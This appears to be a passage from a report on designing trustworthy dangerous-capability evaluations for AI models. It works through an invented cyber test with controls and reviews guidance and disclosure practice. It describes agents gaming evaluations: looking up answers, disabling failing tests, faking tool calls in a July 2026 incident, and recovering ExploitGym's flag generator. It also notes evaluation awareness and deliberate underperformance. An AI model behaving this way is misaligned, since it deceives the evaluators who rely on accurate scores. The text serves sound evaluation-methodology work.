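3. Predict what each of these would score, and write the predictions down. If guessing from the answer options should score 25% but scores 50%, the test contains a cue that nobody planned.
4. Build the items and the controls together. An expert who has just written a task can easily write a matched variant, but may struggle to match the difficulty a year later.
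5. Run positive and negative controls before testing the model. Repair any task that a correct solution fails, or that a script passes without doing the work.
6. Fix the rule for scoring compromised runs. As METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, an evaluator who picks the rule afterwards can pick the conclusion.
7. Report each set of items and each control separately. An average over old and new items hides any difference between them.

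### An invented cyber evaluation

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a model without extra safeguards against hacking. The claim to test is that the model can break into small company networks that have flaws it hasn't seen before. The developer has set an action threshold of 50%, so it will add safeguards if the model can complete half of a set of realistic tasks. Before testing, the evaluators agree to call the capability absent only if the whole 95% interval for the model's success rate lies below 50%, and present only if the whole interval lies above it.

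The evaluators take 100 published competition tasks, 80 of which have write-ups online, and build 80 new tasks. In each task, an agent has to find a flag on a simulated network. The table lists the shortcuts they think of, with a prediction and a control for each.

| Route | Predicted score, published tasks | Predicted score, new tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or remembering the flag from the task description | under 5% | 0% | Give the model the description but no access to the target |
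| Looking up a write-up | up to 80% | 0% | Block known write-up sites and review transcripts |
| Remembering a write-up | up to 80% | 0% | Compare published and new tasks |
| Tricking the scoring program | 0% | 0% | Run scripts that submit random text or crash the target |

The controls work as they should. A program that follows the intended solution passes every task, and the scripts pass none. Professional security testers who have seen neither set solve about 70% of each, which suggests the sets are about equally hard. Before testing the model, the evaluators choose their prompts and agent program using only the published tasks, and decide to count a pass by lookup as a failure.

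| Run | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tasks, every pass counted | 62 of 100 | 62% | 52–72% |
| Published tasks, nine lookups counted as failures | 53 of 100 | 53% | 43–63% |
| New tasks | 33 of 80 | 41% | 30–52% |
| Published task descriptions, no access to the target | 4 of 100 | 4% | 2–10% |

If the evaluators had run only the published tasks and read no transcripts, they would have concluded that the model had the capability. Counting the nine lookups as failures lowers the score to 53%, and the interval then includes the threshold. The reviewers may also have missed some lookups. If they caught 70% of them, as the GPT-5.4 reviewer did in Mohl and colleagues' study, the true number is about 13 and the score should be 49%.

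The model scored 4% from the descriptions alone, so it can rarely guess or remember a flag. Correcting the 53% score for this, using the formula from the opening section, gives 51%. But this control can't detect a remembered *method*, because the model would need access to the target to use one. Only the new tasks address that.

The model's score of 41% on the new tasks isn't strong enough evidence for the developer to announce that it is below the threshold. The interval reaches 52%, and a model that could solve half of such tasks would pass 33 or fewer out of 80 about 7% of the time. The agent program may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability. If it brought out only four fifths, the full ability would be about 52%.

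The controls have lowered the best estimate from 62% to 41%, but under the rule the evaluators agreed in advance, this result neither establishes the capability nor rules it out. If the model's true success rate is 41%, the evaluators would need about 200 new tasks for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 50%, even with a one-sided test. Until the question is settled, whether to add safeguards depends on how bad it would be to add them unnecessarily, compared with leaving them out when they are needed.

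The results also don't establish that the model remembered solutions to the published tasks. It scored 12 points lower on the new tasks, but the interval for that difference runs from −3 to 26 points. If the evaluators had discarded the nine lookup runs instead, the score on the published tasks would have been 53 out of 91, or 58%. The difference would then have been 17 points, with an interval from 2 to 32, and they could have reported a significant drop. Because they fixed the rule in advance, they couldn't choose between the two conclusions after seeing the results.

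### Which shortcuts does official guidance address?

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments on the draft until 31 March. The draft was still the version that government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU cited in July, in *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

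Both of those guides are voluntary. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models can meet some of their legal obligations by following the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which has an appendix on evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion if the developer describes it well.

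Answer lookup and grader gaming get the most practical advice. The International Network warns evaluators about agents that search for answers online, disable failing tests or find solution files in the test environment. It recommends blocking internet access where a task doesn't need it, and using language models to review transcripts once evaluators have checked the models' judgments against those of human reviewers. However, evaluations of agents, where these problems mostly occur, are outside its formal scope, and it notes only that many of its practices apply to them. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the NIST draft treats the decision to allow internet access as particularly consequential because agents may find the answers online.

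In its own tests, CAISI tries to state in the prompt exactly the rules it will enforce. On CVE-Bench, for example, it now tells agents that crashing the server without exploiting the specified flaw counts as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms when language models reviewed the transcripts. For coding tasks, CAISI suggests adding scoring checks that the agent can't see, such as tests with different values, to catch programs that merely contain the expected outputs.

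Most of the guidance on contamination concerns direct exposure to test items. The Commission's examples of good practice include keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings. The network suggests keeping the questions or answers private. Angulo and colleagues point out that McCaslin and colleagues have no criterion for contamination.

NIST goes furthest in keeping items secret. In 2026 it launched AITE, a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the developers never see. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the programme doesn't yet measure dangerous capabilities. Blind data prevent only direct contamination, and a model could still exploit a cue in secret items as easily as in public ones. NIST also cautions that results on these few tasks may not carry over to new data.

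Evaluators can also inflate a score by adjusting prompts until the model does well on the test items. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final score, but it adds that the number of items matters more than the percentages. For the 80 new tasks in the invented evaluation, this split would leave about 20 for the final score, and a score near 41% on 20 tasks has a margin of error of about 22 points. Tuning on the published tasks, as the invented evaluators did, avoids the problem if those tasks are similar enough to the new ones.

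The three documents give the least attention to cues in the items themselves. The Commission's glossary lists "mitigating spurious correlation" as one way to show that an evaluation is valid, but gives no method. The network recommends using diverse items, which are less likely to share a quirk, and measuring separately the skills that make up a capability. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report results under alternative testing conditions, which could include an options-only score. None of the three explicitly calls for a partial-input baseline or a negative control, so a developer could plausibly follow all of them and never discover that choosing the longest option gets almost half of the questions right.

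Shortcuts especially affect one exemption in the EU chapter. A developer doesn't have to arrange an external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model", and part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Suppose the reference model can solve 20% of a test by the target capability and gets half of the rest from a cue, for a score of 60%. A new model that can solve 40% but gets only a quarter of the rest from the cue would score 55%, despite solving twice as much of the test by the target capability. The chapter also requires the developer to know of no difference in capabilities that would materially increase the risk, and to leave a safety margin for measurement error. Those conditions would help only if the developer had measured how much the cue contributes to the scores.

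### Deciding what a score would mean

Several of these documents support the first step of the procedure. The network asks evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they choose a test. It also describes preregistration, in which a team documents and approves its experiments and a draft of its report before starting work with the model.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of their examples, a model answers multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting, on which undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of that skill, so the model needs more testing.

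This asymmetry makes sense for a test that may contain shortcuts, but a model can also do badly because it refused to answer, underperformed on purpose or had a poor setup. The EU chapter therefore requires developers to guard against weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance, and to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask what evidence would make a developer change its conclusion. If the developer can't name a result that would, its conclusion doesn't depend on the test. In the invented evaluation, such a result might be a score on 200 new tasks with its whole interval below 50%.

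### What do evaluators disclose in practice?

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 system cards (reports that developers publish with new models), 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by third-party evaluators. The coders recorded how fully each document reported eight things about the first capability score in its main text. The results cover the 38 documents left after exclusions.

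| What the document reports about the score | Fully reported | Mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups of items | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Whether others can generate fresh items | 11% | 50% |
| Controls for direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Controls for derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Controls for temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Controls for distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
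| Controls for answer lookup (21 documents where it was possible) | 5% | 38% |

No document addressed all five kinds of contamination. Almost all the documents mentioned elicitation, but few gave enough detail to show how hard the evaluators had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Elicitation counted as fully reported only if the document identified the agent program or test software and gave at least two further details, such as the computing budget and the number of attempts.

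The percentages are rough because the two coders often disagreed. Their agreement on the eight questions ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When one coder repeated five documents, their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.84. Some of the low figures are partly due to the scale. If two coders each mark 90% of documents "absent" at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so even a high rate of agreement may score 0. This explains the two scores of zero, where the coders gave the same answer for 79% of documents.

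The disagreement about answer lookup needs a different explanation. In ten of the last 18 disputes, the coders couldn't agree on whether lookup was possible in the evaluation. Readers will probably have the same difficulty if they have to work out from a report whether an agent could have reached the internet. An evaluator can prevent this by stating in one sentence what the agent could access.

System cards disclosed the least. None of the 12 fully reported any of the eight items, and none mentioned a control for direct contamination of the score in question. The rate of reporting elicitation budgets was 0% for system cards and 21% for benchmark papers, although Angulo and colleagues had expected system cards to report them more often.

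The audit is good evidence about a typical published score, but it doesn't show how well developers report dangerous-capability evaluations in particular. A system card may cover dozens of tests, and the first score in the text is often for something like science questions. The coders counted only the controls described for that first test, so a card with a careful section on hacking could still have scored zero. A similar audit of only the scores behind release decisions would be more useful here.

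### System cards from late 2026

Anthropic reports in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cyber tests, which include ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Both tests use known flaws, so to interpret such a gain, readers need to know whether recalled exploits counted and whether the ExploitGym score includes every captured flag or only the approved ones.

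In the same card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. An agent's behavior during a test can therefore be important safety evidence even when it makes the score useless, which is another reason to publish the number of compromised runs.

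A control is also of limited use to readers who don't know how much it changed the result. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic searched the model's internal states for signs that it was treating a behavioural test as a test and letting that affect a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the model's card gives almost no estimate of how this changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

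The criticism concerns alignment tests, but it applies equally to capability tests. If a report gives a score of 62% and states that the agent looked up nine answers, readers can't tell whether the score includes those nine passes. In the invented example, one extra row in the evaluators' table shows whether it does. For evaluation awareness, evaluators could similarly report the score with and without the cues that reveal the test, if they can remove those cues.

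### Filling in a disclosure form

Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to accompany every published score. Its four fields cover results for subgroups, the elicitation budget, contamination controls, and whether others can generate new items. The evaluator marks each type of contamination as "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".

For the 80 new tasks in the invented evaluation, the evaluators could enter "controlled" for direct contamination because nobody had published the tasks. Derivative contamination would be "not controlled" if the experts had adapted flaws from public records. Temporal contamination would not apply, since no task asks the model to predict an event. Distributional contamination would be "not controlled" because the evaluators didn't test altered versions of the tasks. With these entries, readers would have less confidence in the 41% as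 a measure of skill on truly unfamiliar flaws, and they wouldn't assume that using new tasks had ruled out every kind of contamination.

The entry for answer lookup would be "unknown", even though the evaluators reviewed every transcript, because the form's rules allow "controlled" only if they also monitored the boundary of the test environment from outside. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good argument for this rule. Independent investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately faked. They found no successful deletion of logs but couldn't rule it out. A record of network traffic that the agent can't alter is better evidence that it stayed inside the test environment.

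The form has no field for cues in the wording or answer options, or for grader gaming, which Angulo and colleagues regard as a separate problem. An evaluator would have to add the results of the negative controls and partial-input baselines, which takes only a line or two.

### Should test items be secret?

Keeping test questions private protects against direct contamination, and for hazardous subjects it may be the only responsible choice. But it also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the test. O'Brien and colleagues could discover the longest-option cue in WMDP because Li and colleagues had published the questions. In a developer's private test, the same cue could have inflated scores for years.

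Published transcripts and logs have helped evaluators find faults in agent tests too. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and it did not learn that other evaluators ran the test without it until it read transcripts they had posted. Public logs also let people measure afterwards how much agents had gained from the later code changes left in the project histories.

Evaluators can compromise by publishing a representative sample of tasks. CAISI suggests sharing data on some of the tasks while holding the rest back, and McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one example item, with dangerous details removed, and a statement of whether it is typical. Releasing tasks can make a small test less precise. If the evaluators in the invented example published 20 of their 80 new tasks and didn't replace them, the margin of error on the next model's score would rise from about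 11 points to more than 12. The sample also has to be large enough to reveal a cue, because a reader can't discover from one question that the correct option is usually the longest.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer who omits sensitive details from a report give them to a third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. This works only if the third party has enough time and access to run its own controls. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. It also forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluator's test runs without permission, which protects a private test if the developer complies.

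Angulo and colleagues favour publishing the procedure that generates the items, so that anyone can make new ones. They argue that this reduces direct, temporal and distributional contamination. That seems doubtful for distributional contamination, because a developer could use the same procedure to make thousands of practice items, and a model trained on them might learn the pattern without the wider ability. For a biology test, publishing detailed instructions for writing hazardous questions could itself be dangerous.

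A more immediate risk is that agents can learn to generate the flags themselves. In the July 2026 incident, according to Angulo and colleagues, agents taking the ExploitGym test worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its flags, and could then produce the answer to any task without hacking anything. OpenAI reports that the method could be recovered from the benchmark's published code. An evaluator can avoid this, even with a published generator, by making each flag depend on a private random value.

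An evaluator can publish some of the most useful information without revealing any test items: the options-only score, the results of scripts that do no real work, experts' scores on old and new items, and the number of compromised runs. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator ran these controls properly, but an inspector could check a few of them much faster than they could repeat the whole evaluation.
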